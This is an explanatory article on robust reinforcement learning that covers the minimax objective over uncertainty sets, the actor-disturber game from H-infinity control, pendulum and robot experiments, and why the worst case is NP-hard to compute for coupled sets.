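# Robust reinforcement learning as a game between an actor and a disturber: SA-rectangular uncertainty sets and the minimax objective

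## What problem does robust reinforcement learning solve?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. The environment in which the program finally has to act often behaves differently from the one in which it learned. Robust reinforcement learning looks for a way of acting that still does tolerably well when this happens. Researchers usually make this aim precise by imagining an opponent who picks, within stated limits, the worst behaviour the environment could have. The underlying mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which operations researchers developed in the 1950s for problems such as managing warehouse stock.

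### The ordinary problem

A Markov decision process describes a task that unfolds in steps. At each step the environment is in some state s, the learner takes an action a and receives a reward r(s,a), and the environment moves at random to a next state s'. The transition kernel P gives the probability P(s'|s,a) of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

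For example, suppose a machine has two states, W (working) and F (failed). In W, its operator can run it fast for a reward of 10 per step or slow for a reward of 6. The machine breaks with probability 0.10 at each step when run fast and 0.05 when run slow. The operator still collects the reward for the step in which the machine breaks, but after that it stays broken and earns nothing. The two failure probabilities therefore determine the whole transition kernel.

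A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. In general it may use everything observed so far; a stationary policy depends only on the current state. The usual measure of a policy is its expected return,

J(π, P) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ],

where E stands for the average over all the random histories that π and P can produce together. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less and keeps the infinite sum finite. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. There is a second way to read it, which Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces to the original models of the 1950s: 1 − γ is the probability that the whole process simply stops after any given step.

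The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected return from starting in state s and following that policy. It has to agree with itself from one step to the next, because the value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted average value of wherever the process goes next. For the machine under constant fast running this gives

V(W) = 10 + 0.9 × 0.90 × V(W),

where the first factor is the discount and the second is the chance that the machine survives the step. Solving for V(W), and doing the same for any reward and any failure probability p, gives

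V(W) = reward / (0.1 + 0.9p).

The denominator is the chance that the income ends at each step, either because the process stops (0.1) or because it continues and the machine breaks (0.9p). Always running fast is worth 10/0.19 = 52.6, compared with 6/0.145 = 41.4 for always running slow.

With two constant policies one can just compare. For larger problems the standard tool is the Bellman equation, which builds the choice of action into the same step-by-step bookkeeping:

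V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s') ], for every state s,

with the sum running over next states s'. For finitely many states and actions this equation has exactly one solution, and a policy that takes a maximising action in each state is optimal from every starting point. It needs neither memory nor randomness. On the machine, putting V(W) = 52.6 into the right-hand side gives 52.6 for fast and 6 + 0.855 × 52.6 = 51.0 for slow, so the operator should run it fast.

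### Why a policy that is optimal in a simulator can fail

Everything above assumes that the kernel is known. In practice, the learner works with a nominal kernel, taken from a simulator or estimated from data, and the real environment's kernel may differ from it.

Robotics supplies the most tangible cases. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) catalogues the ways in which simulators differ from the real world. For example, simulators rarely model batteries, but the torque a motor can deliver scales with the battery's voltage, which sags under load and with age. A policy trained in simulation may therefore command a rapid movement that the real joint cannot produce. The same state and action then lead to a different next state, which means that the simulator and the real robot have different transition kernels. Friction, contact between surfaces and the wear of parts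 cause similar problems.

A small error in the kernel often reduces the return only slightly, but the loss can be large because the kernel acts at every step and its errors compound. For a stationary policy the value function is (I − γL)⁻¹ρ, where L is the matrix of state-to-state probabilities under that policy, ρ is the vector of expected one-step rewards and I is the identity matrix. Because the kernel appears inside a matrix inverse, Grand-Clément concludes that a policy that is good for the estimated kernel may not be good for kernels close to it. In the machine example, if the true probability that fast running breaks the machine is 0.25 instead of 0.10, the value of running fast falls from 52.6 to 30.8, or about 42 per cent. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the two environments (0.10 against 0.25), from the performance gap, which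 is the difference in return for a particular policy (about 22). The performance gap is the one that matters, and it depends on the policy as well as on the simulator.

Another, less obvious cause of failure gets worse as the learning algorithm improves. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) call it simulator exploitation in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. A learner searches through a vast number of policies and keeps the one with the highest simulated return. That policy may be good, or the simulator may overstate its return. Errors that understate a policy's return do no visible harm, because the learner discards that policy. So even if the simulator's errors are as often pessimistic as optimistic, the chosen policy will tend to be one that benefits from the optimistic ones. High average accuracy doesn't prevent this. Dann and colleagues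 point out that a model can be 99 per cent accurate and still be wrong about one crucial transition, which a policy can then visit repeatedly.

Robust reinforcement learning assumes that the nominal kernel is wrong by some amount and changes the criterion the learner uses to rank policies. The more obvious response to this error is to improve the simulator, and Dann and colleagues propose training a better one by searching for the policies whose simulated and real returns differ most.

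### The minimax objective

The new ingredient is the uncertainty set, written U here: the set of all transition kernels that the designer wants to guard against. It normally surrounds the nominal kernel P₀. A simple version contains every kernel whose entries each lie within some distance ε of the nominal entries,

|P(s'|s,a) − P₀(s'|s,a)| ≤ ε for all s, a and s',

and ε is then the radius of the set. For the machine, suppose the designer allows the failure probability to lie anywhere in [0.05, 0.25] for fast running and anywhere in [0.04, 0.06] for slow running. (How one arrives at such intervals is a problem of its own.)

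The robust value of a policy is its expected return under the worst kernel in U. The minimax objective is to make this as large as possible:

max over π of min over P in U of J(π, P).

If U contains only the nominal kernel, the minimum has nothing to choose from and the ordinary problem comes back.

The formula can be read as a game between two players. The actor chooses the policy to maximize the expected return. The disturber, also called the adversary or nature, knows the policy and chooses the kernel from U to minimize that same return, so the game is zero-sum. The actor's policy can respond to events as they happen, but in this basic version the disturber must keep one kernel for the whole run. The disturber is included to cover whichever kernel in U turns out to be the real one, so the game is useful even when there is no hostile opponent. If the real kernel lies in U, the expected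 return cannot fall below the robust value.

Grand-Clément proves that, with finitely many states and actions, an optimal policy exists for any non-empty uncertainty set. If the set is also closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, then every policy has a worst kernel, though both the optimal policy and the worst kernels may be hard to find.

For the machine, though, it is easy. More failures always mean less return, so the disturber goes to the top of each interval.

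| Constant policy | Reward per step | Nominal failure probability | Nominal value | Allowed failure probability | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0.10 | 52.6 | 0.05 to 0.25 | 30.8 |
| Slow | 6 | 0.05 | 41.4 | 0.04 to 0.06 | 39.0 |

The minimax objective selects slow running because it does better under the worst kernel, even though fast running does better under the nominal one. Switching between the two speeds at random does not help, because its worst-case value is between 30.8 and 39.0.

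Running slow raises the guaranteed return by about 8 units, but lowers the return by about 11 if the nominal kernel is correct. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends almost entirely on how plausible a failure probability of 0.25 is for fast running. If that upper limit were below about 0.174, fast running would be the robust choice as well as the nominal one. The lower limit of 0.05 doesn't affect the choice. Fast running would be worth 69.0 at that probability, but the minimax objective depends only on the worst case.

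Worst-case design is usually criticized for ignoring how likely each environment is. The uncertainty set assigns no probabilities to its members, so a barely credible kernel counts as much as the most likely one. The survey *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore describes the solutions as conservative. The worst-case criterion is easiest to defend when the rare case is what matters. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) gives safety, critical missions and regulation as reasons to demand good performance in environments that would carry little weight in any average.

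Roboticists often use domain randomisation for the same purpose. As *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) defines it, this method trains a policy on simulators with randomly drawn parameters and maximises the expected return over that distribution. The minimax objective instead maximises the return under the worst member of a set. The two objectives can favour different policies for the same intervals. If failure probabilities are drawn uniformly from those in the table, fast running has an average return of 44.8 and slow running 41.4, so domain randomisation would select fast running.

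### What the objective covers

The minimax objective protects against changes in the dynamics. In principle, the uncertainty set can include anything that alters the probabilities of the next state given the true state and the chosen action, such as a heavier load, a slippery floor, a gust of wind, or a higher failure rate. It can also include some faults in the actor's own equipment. If a motor sometimes executes the wrong command, averaging the next-state probabilities for the intended and wrong commands, weighted by how often the motor executes each, gives another transition kernel. This works as long as the reward does not depend on which command the motor executed.

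*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the differences between training and deployment into gaps in observations, actions, transitions and rewards. The minimax objective as defined here addresses only the transition gap.

Falsified observations are the case most often confused with uncertainty about the transition kernel. Suppose the machine had a third state, worn, in which the operator ought to slow down, and a faulty gauge showed a worn machine as sound. The operator would run it fast and break it, even though the kernel was exactly as the designer had assumed. An observation attack causes such errors deliberately, for example by slightly altering a camera image so that a neural network misreads the scene. The machine behaves as though the operator had chosen a different action, but the false reading can't be treated as a change in dynamics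 within the uncertainty set. That set is defined independently of the policy, while the policy determines which action replaces which.

Experiments suggest that the distinction matters in practice. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) took a robot-control model that turns camera images and instructions into movements and trained it further to insert a battery into a computer mouse. They then tested it in simulation under several kinds of disturbance. At the largest disturbances they measured, the model kept 95 per cent of its normal performance under altered gravity but only 33 per cent under image blur. This is one model on one task, but it shows that a model can tolerate changed physics without tolerating bad images.

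The objective also doesn't account for wrong rewards, because it takes r as known. If fast running actually earned 13 per step instead of 10, its worst-case value would be 40.0, just above the 39.0 for slow running, and the robust choice would switch back to fast. Modeling the failure probabilities more carefully would not reveal the mistake. Uncertain rewards can have their own uncertainty set, which Grand-Clément treats as a separate and somewhat easier problem.

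The guarantee also does not cover kernels outside the set. If the designer assumed that slow running breaks the machine with probability at most 0.06, but the true probability is 0.10, then slow running is worth 31.6, less than the guaranteed 39.0. Even inside the set, the guarantee is only about the expected return, which is an average over possible runs. A machine that runs slow under the most favourable kernel in U can still break on its first step, in which case its operator collects 6.

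## How did the disturber enter reinforcement learning?

The idea of a disturber came to reinforcement learning from control engineering. In the 1980s, control engineers developed H-infinity control, a method for building a controller that keeps a machine steady under the worst disturbance rather than a typical one. Başar and Bernhard (2008), in *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs*, describe the problem as finding controllers that perform acceptably for a family of machines instead of a single one. Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya brought the method into reinforcement learning in a 2000 conference paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (the 2022 survey has the same title), and published a longer journal version in 2005. They called their two players the actor and the disturber.

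### A modelling error as a disturbance

Morimoto and Doya work in continuous time. The state x is a list of numbers, such as an angle and a speed, and it changes at a rate x' = f(x,u,w), where u is the action and w is a disturbance. The disturbance can represent an outside force, such as a gust of wind, or an error in the model.

Their test problem, a pendulum that a motor has to swing up and balance, shows how. Suppose the designer's model has a mass of 1 kg, a length of 1 m and a friction coefficient of 0.01. With θ for the angle from upright and T for the motor's torque, the model is

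θ'' = 9.8 sin θ − 0.01 θ' + T.

If the real pendulum weighs 3 kg and has a friction coefficient of 0.3, it obeys

θ'' = 9.8 sin θ − 0.10 θ' + T/3.

Gravity accelerates both pendulums equally, but the motor has less effect on the heavy one. The designer can keep the first equation and add a disturbance w = −0.09 θ' − 0.67 T to account for the difference. Getting the mass wrong therefore has nearly the same effect as an outside force that always cancels two-thirds of the motor's torque.

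Morimoto and Doya avoid modelling errors as Gaussian noise because a disturbance caused by a modelling error can be strongly correlated over time. Random noise pushes one way as often as the other and averages out, but a correlated disturbance can keep pushing in the same direction.

H-infinity control deals with the correlation by assuming nothing about w except its size. Let z be the error output, which lists everything the designer wants to keep small, usually the deviation from the target and the effort used to correct it. The controlled machine turns a disturbance w into an error z, and the modelling error turns z back into a disturbance, just as the wrong mass turns torque into a disturbance. A small disturbance can grow each time it goes around this loop.

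The small-gain theorem gives a condition that guarantees the loop is stable. The size of a signal is the square root of its squared magnitude integrated over time, and the gain is the largest possible ratio of output size to input size. For a linear system, this gain is the H-infinity norm. If the gain from w to z is at most η, and the modelling error is itself stable with a gain below 1/η, then the loop is stable, because the product of the two gains is below 1 and a signal shrinks each time it goes around. A smaller η therefore lets the controller tolerate larger modelling errors.

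### The differential game

Requiring a gain of at most η is the same as requiring that, starting from rest,

∫ ( |z|² − η²|w|² ) dt ≤ 0 for every disturbance w.

To check every disturbance it is enough to check the worst one, and this is where the second player comes in. The controller chooses u to make the integral small and the disturber chooses w to make it large:

V = min over u, max over w, of ∫ ( |z|² − η²|w|² ) dt.

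This is a differential game, in which the players act continuously on a system that follows a differential equation. The actor minimises here because z is a cost. The disturber gains from any error it causes but is penalised η² for each unit of squared disturbance, so it acts only where the error it causes outweighs the penalty.

The counterpart of the Bellman equation for this game is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

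0 = min over u, max over w, of [ |z|² − η²|w|² + (∂V/∂x) f(x,u,w) ].

The first term is the error cost building up now, and the second is the disturber's penalty. The third is the rate at which the remaining cost V changes as the state moves, because f gives the direction of movement and ∂V/∂x measures how much V changes in that direction. The three terms sum to zero when both sides play their best, so the remaining cost falls at the rate the error cost builds up, minus the disturber's penalty.

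The equation rarely has a solution in closed form, but it does when the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic. Take a single number x that drifts away from 0 if nobody acts,

x' = x + w + u, with running cost x² + u² − η²w².

Try V = px². Minimising the bracket over u gives u = −px, so p is the feedback gain, which says how hard the actor pushes back for each unit of deviation. Maximising over w gives w = (p/η²)x, a push away from 0 that grows with the deviation. Putting both back leaves

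(1 − 1/η²) p² − 2p − 1 = 0.

When η is so large that the disturber does best not to act, the positive solution is p = 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, which gives the ordinary optimal controller. The solution rises to 3.10 at η = 2 and to 12.0 at η = 1.1. For η ≤ 1 the equation has no positive solution, and no controller can both stabilise the system and meet the requirement. To hold x steady against a constant push w, the actor has to push back slightly harder than w, and its own effort counts as part of z, so the gain from w to z always exceeds 1.

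At η = 2, starting from x = 1 with no disturbance, the robust controller has a total cost of 2.53, only about 5 per cent more than the ordinary controller's 2.41. It reduces the gain from w to z from 1.85 to 1.55, although the ordinary controller already met the target of 2. The small-gain theorem is quite conservative, because it has to cover every kind of error of a given size, including ones much more destabilizing than a wrong drift rate. If the true drift is (1 + δ)x instead of x, the theorem guarantees stability at η = 2 for δ below 0.5, but the robust controller keeps the system stable for any δ below 2.10, and the ordinary one for any δ below 1.41.

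### The actor-disturber-critic

Solving the game this way requires the equations of motion. Morimoto and Doya wanted to learn the solution from experience, and for an arbitrary reward instead of a squared error. They therefore flipped the signs, so that the actor maximises, and defined an augmented reward

q = r(x,u) + η²|w|².

The disturber's payment now appears as a bonus to the actor for withstanding the disturbance. They also discounted the future, with a time constant τ in place of γ; over a short time step Δt the two correspond as γ = 1 − Δt/τ. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation becomes

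V/τ = max over u, min over w, of [ r + η²|w|² + (∂V/∂x) f(x,u,w) ].

Their architecture has three learners. The actor maps states to actions, the disturber maps states to disturbances, and the critic estimates the value V of each state. Learning repeats the following steps.

1. The actor outputs its current choice of u plus a little random noise n_u. The disturber does the same with w and n_w. The noise is how each of them tries something new.
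2. The environment moves, and the learners compute q from the reward and the disturbance.
3. The critic computes the temporal-difference error, δ = q − V/τ + V', where V' is the rate at which its estimate is changing along the path. If the estimates are correct for the current pair of players, δ averages zero. A positive δ means that things are going better for the actor than the critic predicted. The continuous-time form comes from earlier work by Doya, in *Temporal Difference Learning in Continuous Time and Space*.
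4. The critic changes its parameters in proportion to δ, giving part of the credit to recently visited states.
5. The actor changes its parameters in proportion to +δ n_u, and the disturber in proportion to −δ n_w, each multiplied by the sensitivity of its own output to the parameter.

The opposite signs in the last step turn ordinary learning into a game. Suppose the actor's noise added torque and δ is positive. The actor will then use more torque in that state. If the disturber's noise added a push to the left at the same time, the disturber will push less to the left in that state, because the push appears to have helped the actor.

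The actor and the disturber experiment at the same time but share one δ, so it is hard to tell whose experiment changed it. Morimoto's doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Decomposition and Min-max Strategy for Fast and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, calls this a credit assignment problem and avoids it by training the two in turns. Later researchers who used large neural networks for both players ran into instability.

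A second version of the method computes the best action and the worst disturbance directly from the slope of the critic's value function, without separate networks for the two players. It requires a partial model, known or estimated, of how strongly u and w act on the state. This version produced the best-known result.

### What the pendulum tests showed

Morimoto and Doya first checked their method against a known solution. The pendulum is almost linear near the upright position, where H-infinity theory gives the exact answer through a Riccati equation, the matrix form of the quadratic for p above. They ran the method on the linearised pendulum with η = 2. Over about 300 trials, the critic's parameters converged to the Riccati solution, and the separately trained actor and disturber came close to it. The trials started from a controller that already balanced the pendulum, so the test shows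 that the method can refine a working controller into the correct one, but not that it can find the correct one from scratch.

The second test was the full swing-up, for which no exact answer is available. They trained a robust and a standard controller on a pendulum of 1.0 kg with a friction coefficient of 0.01. Both learned the task, and the standard one needed fewer swings. They then changed the mass to 3.0 kg and the friction coefficient to 0.3 without retraining. The robust controller still swung the pendulum up, but the standard one did not.

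This is very little evidence, because it comes from one simulated pendulum with one altered setting, in which mass and friction changed together, and the paper reports no repeated training runs. The alteration also suited the method. With the experiment's settings (η = 0.22 and an effort penalty of 0.04u²), the two players' formulas give a worst disturbance of −0.83u, so the disturber cancels 83 per cent of the actor's torque. As the equations above show, tripling the mass has the same effect as cancelling 67 per cent. The controller had in effect trained against a heavier pendulum than the one in the test. The same success with an error that the disturber could not imitate so well, such as a delay in the motor, would be more surprising.

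In a more informative comparison, Morimoto trained controllers on the 1.0 kg pendulum at several values of η and recorded the heaviest pendulum each could swing up and balance.

| η | Heaviest pendulum (kg) |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.50 |
| 0.45 | 2.18 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.55 | 1.88 |
| 0.60 | 1.76 |
| No disturber | 1.70 |

The order is exactly what the theory predicts, and it is less likely to arise by luck than a single success. But the thesis tested the actor-disturber-critic, with its separately trained disturber, under much milder conditions, with a mass of 1.3 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.2. It passed that test, and an actor trained without a disturber failed.

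The results were weaker on a harder task, in which a simulated robot with three links and two joints had to stand up from the floor. With the friction used in training, the standard controller succeeded in 27 of 100 trials and the robust one in 17. When Morimoto raised the friction at the hip sixfold, the standard controller fell to 11 successes and the robust one stayed at 17. The standard controller clearly got worse, but the robust one may not have been better after the change, because a gap of 17 to 11 could easily be chance with 100 trials each.

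A striking early result comes from a related method that plans with a known model instead of learning by trial and error. In *Minimax Differential Dynamic Programming*, Morimoto and Atkeson planned the gait of a simulated two-legged robot against a disturber, then added joint friction that the model lacked. At the higher of two friction levels, the robot walked more than 1,000 steps. With the same planner but no disturber, it fell after 24. A simple hand-tuned controller lasted 49 steps, so the standard planner, optimising for an inaccurate model, did worse than a controller that was not optimised. At the lower friction level, the robot stayed up with all three, and the robust plan used about 12 per cent more control effort than the standard one.

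### A price or a limit

The disturber in these experiments differs from the one in the minimax objective, which can choose any kernel in the uncertainty set without penalty but none outside it. Morimoto and Doya's disturber can apply a force of any size, but it is penalized for every force it applies. The 2022 survey accordingly puts the two approaches in separate categories, one for uncertain transitions and one for disturbing forces.

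In the scalar example, limiting the disturbance and penalizing it can lead to the same policy but give different guarantees. Suppose the disturber faces no penalty but must keep |w| within 0.39|x|. It always pushes at the limit, and the actor's best reply is a feedback gain of 3.10, the same as under the penalty with η = 2. Under the limit, the total cost from x = 1 is at most 3.10, provided the disturbance stays within 0.39|x|. Under the penalty, the total cost is at most 3.10 + 4∫w² dt for any disturbance. This bound gets weaker as the disturbance grows, and 3.10 alone no longer bounds the actor's actual cost.

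In this example, a looser limit always gives a larger but finite gain, while a penalty weight of η ≤ 1 leaves the game without a solution. The designer also needs different knowledge to set each one. A limit is a claim about the world, such as "the failure probability is at most 0.25", which someone could check against data. The penalty weight sets the trade-off between disturbance and performance, and in practice the designer tunes it. A designer can also use both. In the stand-up task, Morimoto combined the penalty with a cap on the disturber's torque of 10 newton-metres, compared with 24 for the actor.

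Hard limits on transition probabilities have a separate, older history in operations research. Silver (1963) took up the subject in an MIT technical report, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*. Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, treated it as a game with finitely many states, discrete time steps and discounted rewards. They solved the max-min problem with variants of policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. They also solved the optimistic max-max problem, in which nature helps the actor, and used the two answers as lower and upper bounds in a Bayesian version that assigns probabilities to the possible kernels.

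*Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (1994) continued this work by using linear inequalities to limit the next-state probabilities for each state and action. These can express a statistical confidence limit or an ordinary-language statement of how likely something is. The intervals for the machine's failure probabilities are inequalities of this kind. In 2005 Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui worked out a general theory of when the actor can solve a game with hard limits one step at a time.

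## Why is the worst case hard to compute for an arbitrary uncertainty set?

The machine's worst kernel was easy to find, but for arbitrary uncertainty sets no known method is always fast, even when the policy is given. Grand-Clément points out that this is surprising. Under a stationary policy, the probability of moving from s to s' is the sum of π(a|s)P(s'|s,a) over the actions, so the policy and the kernel enter the return in much the same way. Yet finding the worst kernel for a given policy can be intractable, even though the Bellman equation quickly yields the best policy for a given kernel.

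Optimizing the policy and finding the worst-case transitions both look hard. If a task has two decisions in a row, the return contains the product of the policy's probabilities in the two states and the product of the two transition probabilities. A function with such products can have several local optima, so a local search may stop at one that is not the global optimum.

### Choosing state by state

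The actor and the disturber choose from different kinds of sets. A stationary policy is a list with one entry per state. If one policy does better in state 1 and another does better in state 2, the actor can combine the first policy's entry for state 1 with the second policy's entry for state 2, and the result is still a policy. The Bellman equation relies on this freedom to choose separately in each state, which works because a better choice in one state never lowers the value of another.

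If the disturber could also combine entries freely, it could use the same procedure, because its problem would be an ordinary Markov decision process in which it picks a next-state distribution in each state to minimize the return. But an arbitrary uncertainty set doesn't give it this freedom. Suppose a robot has to push a crate across a floor and then brake before it reaches a wall. High friction makes the pushing harder and low friction makes the braking harder, but the floor has only one friction coefficient. The disturber cannot combine the pushing entries of a high-friction kernel with the braking entries of a low-friction one, because the resulting kernel is not in the set.

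In a coupled set like this one, the disturber's choice in one state restricts its choice in another. Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, draw such a set as a diagram in which the same variable labels arrows leaving two states. With a single friction coefficient, a designer can try many values and keep the worst. This stops working when the set has many parameters linked by many conditions.

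### The Hamiltonian cycle reduction

A directed graph is a set of points (vertices) joined by one-way connections (edges). A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the edges that visits every vertex exactly once and then returns to the start. Deciding whether a graph has such a cycle is a well-known hard problem. With 20 vertices there are about 10¹⁷ possible orders in which to visit them, and although some methods are faster than trying them all, no known method is fast on every large graph.

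Goh, Bayati and colleagues, in *Data Uncertainty in Markov Chains*, showed that anyone who could compute worst-case returns could also solve this problem. Grand-Clément gives a version of their proof. It turns a graph with N vertices into a decision process as follows:

- The states are the vertices, and each has only one action, so the actor has no choice to make.
- The reward is 1 at the start vertex and 0 everywhere else.
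- The uncertainty set contains every kernel that moves only along edges and is doubly stochastic, which means that the probabilities leaving each vertex sum to 1 and so do the probabilities entering it.

The probabilities leaving a vertex sum to 1 in any kernel. The condition on the entering probabilities couples the states, because raising the probability of moving to the start from one vertex requires lowering it from others. Without this condition, the task would often be trivial, because the disturber could move the process away from the start and keep it circling elsewhere forever.

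With the condition, the disturber can only delay each return to the start. Let τ be the number of steps until the process first comes back. Each return restores the original situation, so the value of the start vertex satisfies

V = 1 + E[γ^τ] V, and therefore V = 1 / (1 − E[γ^τ]).

In the long run, a doubly stochastic kernel makes the process spend equal time at all the vertices that it keeps visiting. There are at most N of these, so the average of τ is at most N. Varying τ around its average doesn't help the disturber either, because γ^τ is a convex function of τ. For example, with γ = 0.9, coming back after 3 or 7 steps with equal probability gives an average γ^τ of 0.604, compared with 0.590 for always coming back after 5. It follows that

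V ≥ 1 / (1 − γ^N),

with equality only if the process always comes back after exactly N steps.

If the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, the disturber reaches this bound by following it. The converse is less obvious because the disturber may randomise. By Birkhoff's theorem, every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices. Each permutation matrix gives every vertex a single successor, so it splits the vertices into separate cycles. If the start were on a cycle shorter than N in any of them, the process could follow that cycle and return early. So if the process always takes exactly N steps to return, every permutation matrix in the average must describe a Hamiltonian cycle. The worst-case return therefore equals 1/(1 − γ^N) exactly when the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle.

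Two graphs with five vertices show the difference. The first is a ring, A→B→C→D→E→A. The second is a bow tie, made of the triangles ABC and ADE, which share only A and have edges in both directions. The bow tie has no Hamiltonian cycle, because any route through all five vertices has to pass through A in the middle. Starting from A with γ = 0.9, the returns are:

| Graph | Kernel | Steps to come back to A | Return |
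|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | Follow the ring | Always 5 | 2.44 |
| Bow tie | Go around one triangle | Always 3 | 3.69 |
| Bow tie | Worst kernel | 3, 5, 7, … (average 5) | 2.58 |

Under the worst kernel for the bow tie, the agent moves from A to B or D with equal probability. From B it always goes to C, and from C it returns to A or B with equal probability. The other triangle works the same way. This kernel matches the ring's average of five steps, but its randomness keeps the return above 2.44.

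Checking only the corners of the set, meaning the kernels that are not mixtures of others, can miss the worst kernel. In the bow tie, every corner sends the process around one triangle and has a return of 3.69, but the worst kernel is an equal mixture of two corners.

### What NP-hardness means in practice

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The Hamiltonian cycle problem is in NP because a computer can check a proposed route in one pass along it. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. The Hamiltonian cycle problem is NP-hard, so the reduction shows that computing the worst-case return is too. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms,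 but nobody has proved this.

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that evaluating a policy is hard when linear inequalities define the uncertainty set. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023) point out in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can therefore compute the worst case in time polynomial in both the size of the problem and the number of correct digits.

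An NP-hard class of problems can include many easy ones. With only two kernels in the set, evaluating a policy requires solving two systems of linear equations, although *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that finding the best policy can still be NP-hard. Some larger coupled sets are also manageable, including a family identified in *Non-rectangular Robust MDPs with Normed Uncertainty Sets* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). But even simple coupling can make a problem hard. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) limits how many states can deviate from the nominal model, and proves that finding a robust policy is NP-hard even if the possible values in each state form a line segment.

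An exact answer may also be unnecessary. With γ = 0.9 and 100 vertices, the Hamiltonian cycle proof depends on distinguishing a return of 1.000027 from one that may be only slightly higher, such as 1.000033 for a cycle of 98 vertices. That difference is too small to matter in practice, so this proof alone is weak evidence that the worst case is hard to approximate when γ is well below 1.

A different proof shows that even approximate answers can be hard to compute. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) uses 3-SAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Each condition gives required values for three variables and holds if at least one variable has its required value. In the construction, the policy sets the variables, the disturber chooses which condition to test, and the actor incurs a cost if it fails. The best worst-case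 cost is 0 if some setting satisfies every condition, and at least 0.5γ³/(1 − γ) otherwise, which is about 3.6 for γ = 0.9. An algorithm that always found a policy whose worst-case cost was within 3.6 of the best would therefore solve 3-SAT. The uncertainty set in this proof is a finite list of kernels, so a policy can be evaluated by going through the list, and the difficulty lies in finding a good policy.

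A designer can accept a slow algorithm, accept an approximate answer, or choose a different uncertainty set. Li and colleagues offer algorithms for the first two options. One is a randomised search that finds the true worst kernel but can take a very long time. The other is fast, but its error grows with how strongly the set couples the states. Goh and colleagues chose a different set to compare screening methods for colorectal cancer. Their set had no condition like the one on entering probabilities, and policy iteration found the best and worst cases in fewer than ten rounds, even though the model had more than 15,000 states.

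### When one parameter governs two states

Coupling also means that, even with unlimited computing power, there may be no uniformly optimal policy to find, that is, no policy that is best for every starting state, fixed or random. An ordinary Markov decision process always has one.

Grand-Clément's example sets γ = 0, so only the first reward counts. The expected rewards in two states depend on the same unknown probability p, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. In the first state, the best action gives an average reward of 1 − p, and the only other action always gives −1. In the second state, a safe action gives 0, while a risky one gives 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, for an average of 2p − 1. Let y be the probability that the actor takes the safe action in the second state.

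If the process starts in the second state, the return is (1 − y)(2p − 1). The disturber chooses p = 0 and the actor loses 1 − y, so the actor's best choice is y = 1, which guarantees a return of 0.

Now suppose that the process starts in either state with equal probability. The return is

½ [ (1 − p) + (1 − y)(2p − 1) ],

which equals y/2 at p = 0 and (1 − y)/2 at p = 1. For any other p it lies between these two, so the disturber chooses whichever is lower. The actor's best choice is y = ½, which guarantees ¼. Always playing safe would guarantee only 0.

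The risky action is a useful hedge here because it earns the most when p is high, which is when the first state earns the least. At y = ½ the two effects cancel, and the return is ¼ for every p. An actor that is certain to start in the second state has nothing to hedge against, so the two starts require different policies. Remembering the past cannot help because only the first action matters.

This result requires the starting state to be random. Grand-Clément also proves that some policy is optimal for every known starting state, although its actions may have to depend on the starting state as well as the current one.

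### Why the value function loses its meaning

Dynamic programming, the step-by-step method behind the Bellman equation, relies on each state having a single value. For a single kernel, the return from a random start is simply the average of these values. In the example, worst-case values do not average in this way:

| Policy in the second state | Worst case from the first state | Worst case from the second state | Average of the two | Robust value for the random start |
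|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe (y = 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe half the time (y = ½) | 0, at p = 1 | −½, at p = 0 | −¼ | ¼ |

The average of −¼ combines p = 1 in one state with p = 0 in the other, which no kernel in the set does. It is a valid lower bound on the robust value, but comparing the two policies by this bound ranks them in the wrong order.

The problem remains even when the starting state is known, because the Bellman equation averages next-state values at every step. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and the process starts in a third state that gives no reward, moves to each of the other two with equal probability, and ends after one more reward. Calculating the worst case separately for each state gives both later states a value of 0, so the resulting policy always plays safe and the third state's value is also 0. Playing safe half the time would guarantee 0.9 × ¼ = 0.225.

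An actor following the better plan would also have a reason to abandon it. Once it reached the second state, the worst case from there would make it prefer to play safe. Li and colleagues describe such problems as not time consistent and conclude that they satisfy no Bellman-type equation.

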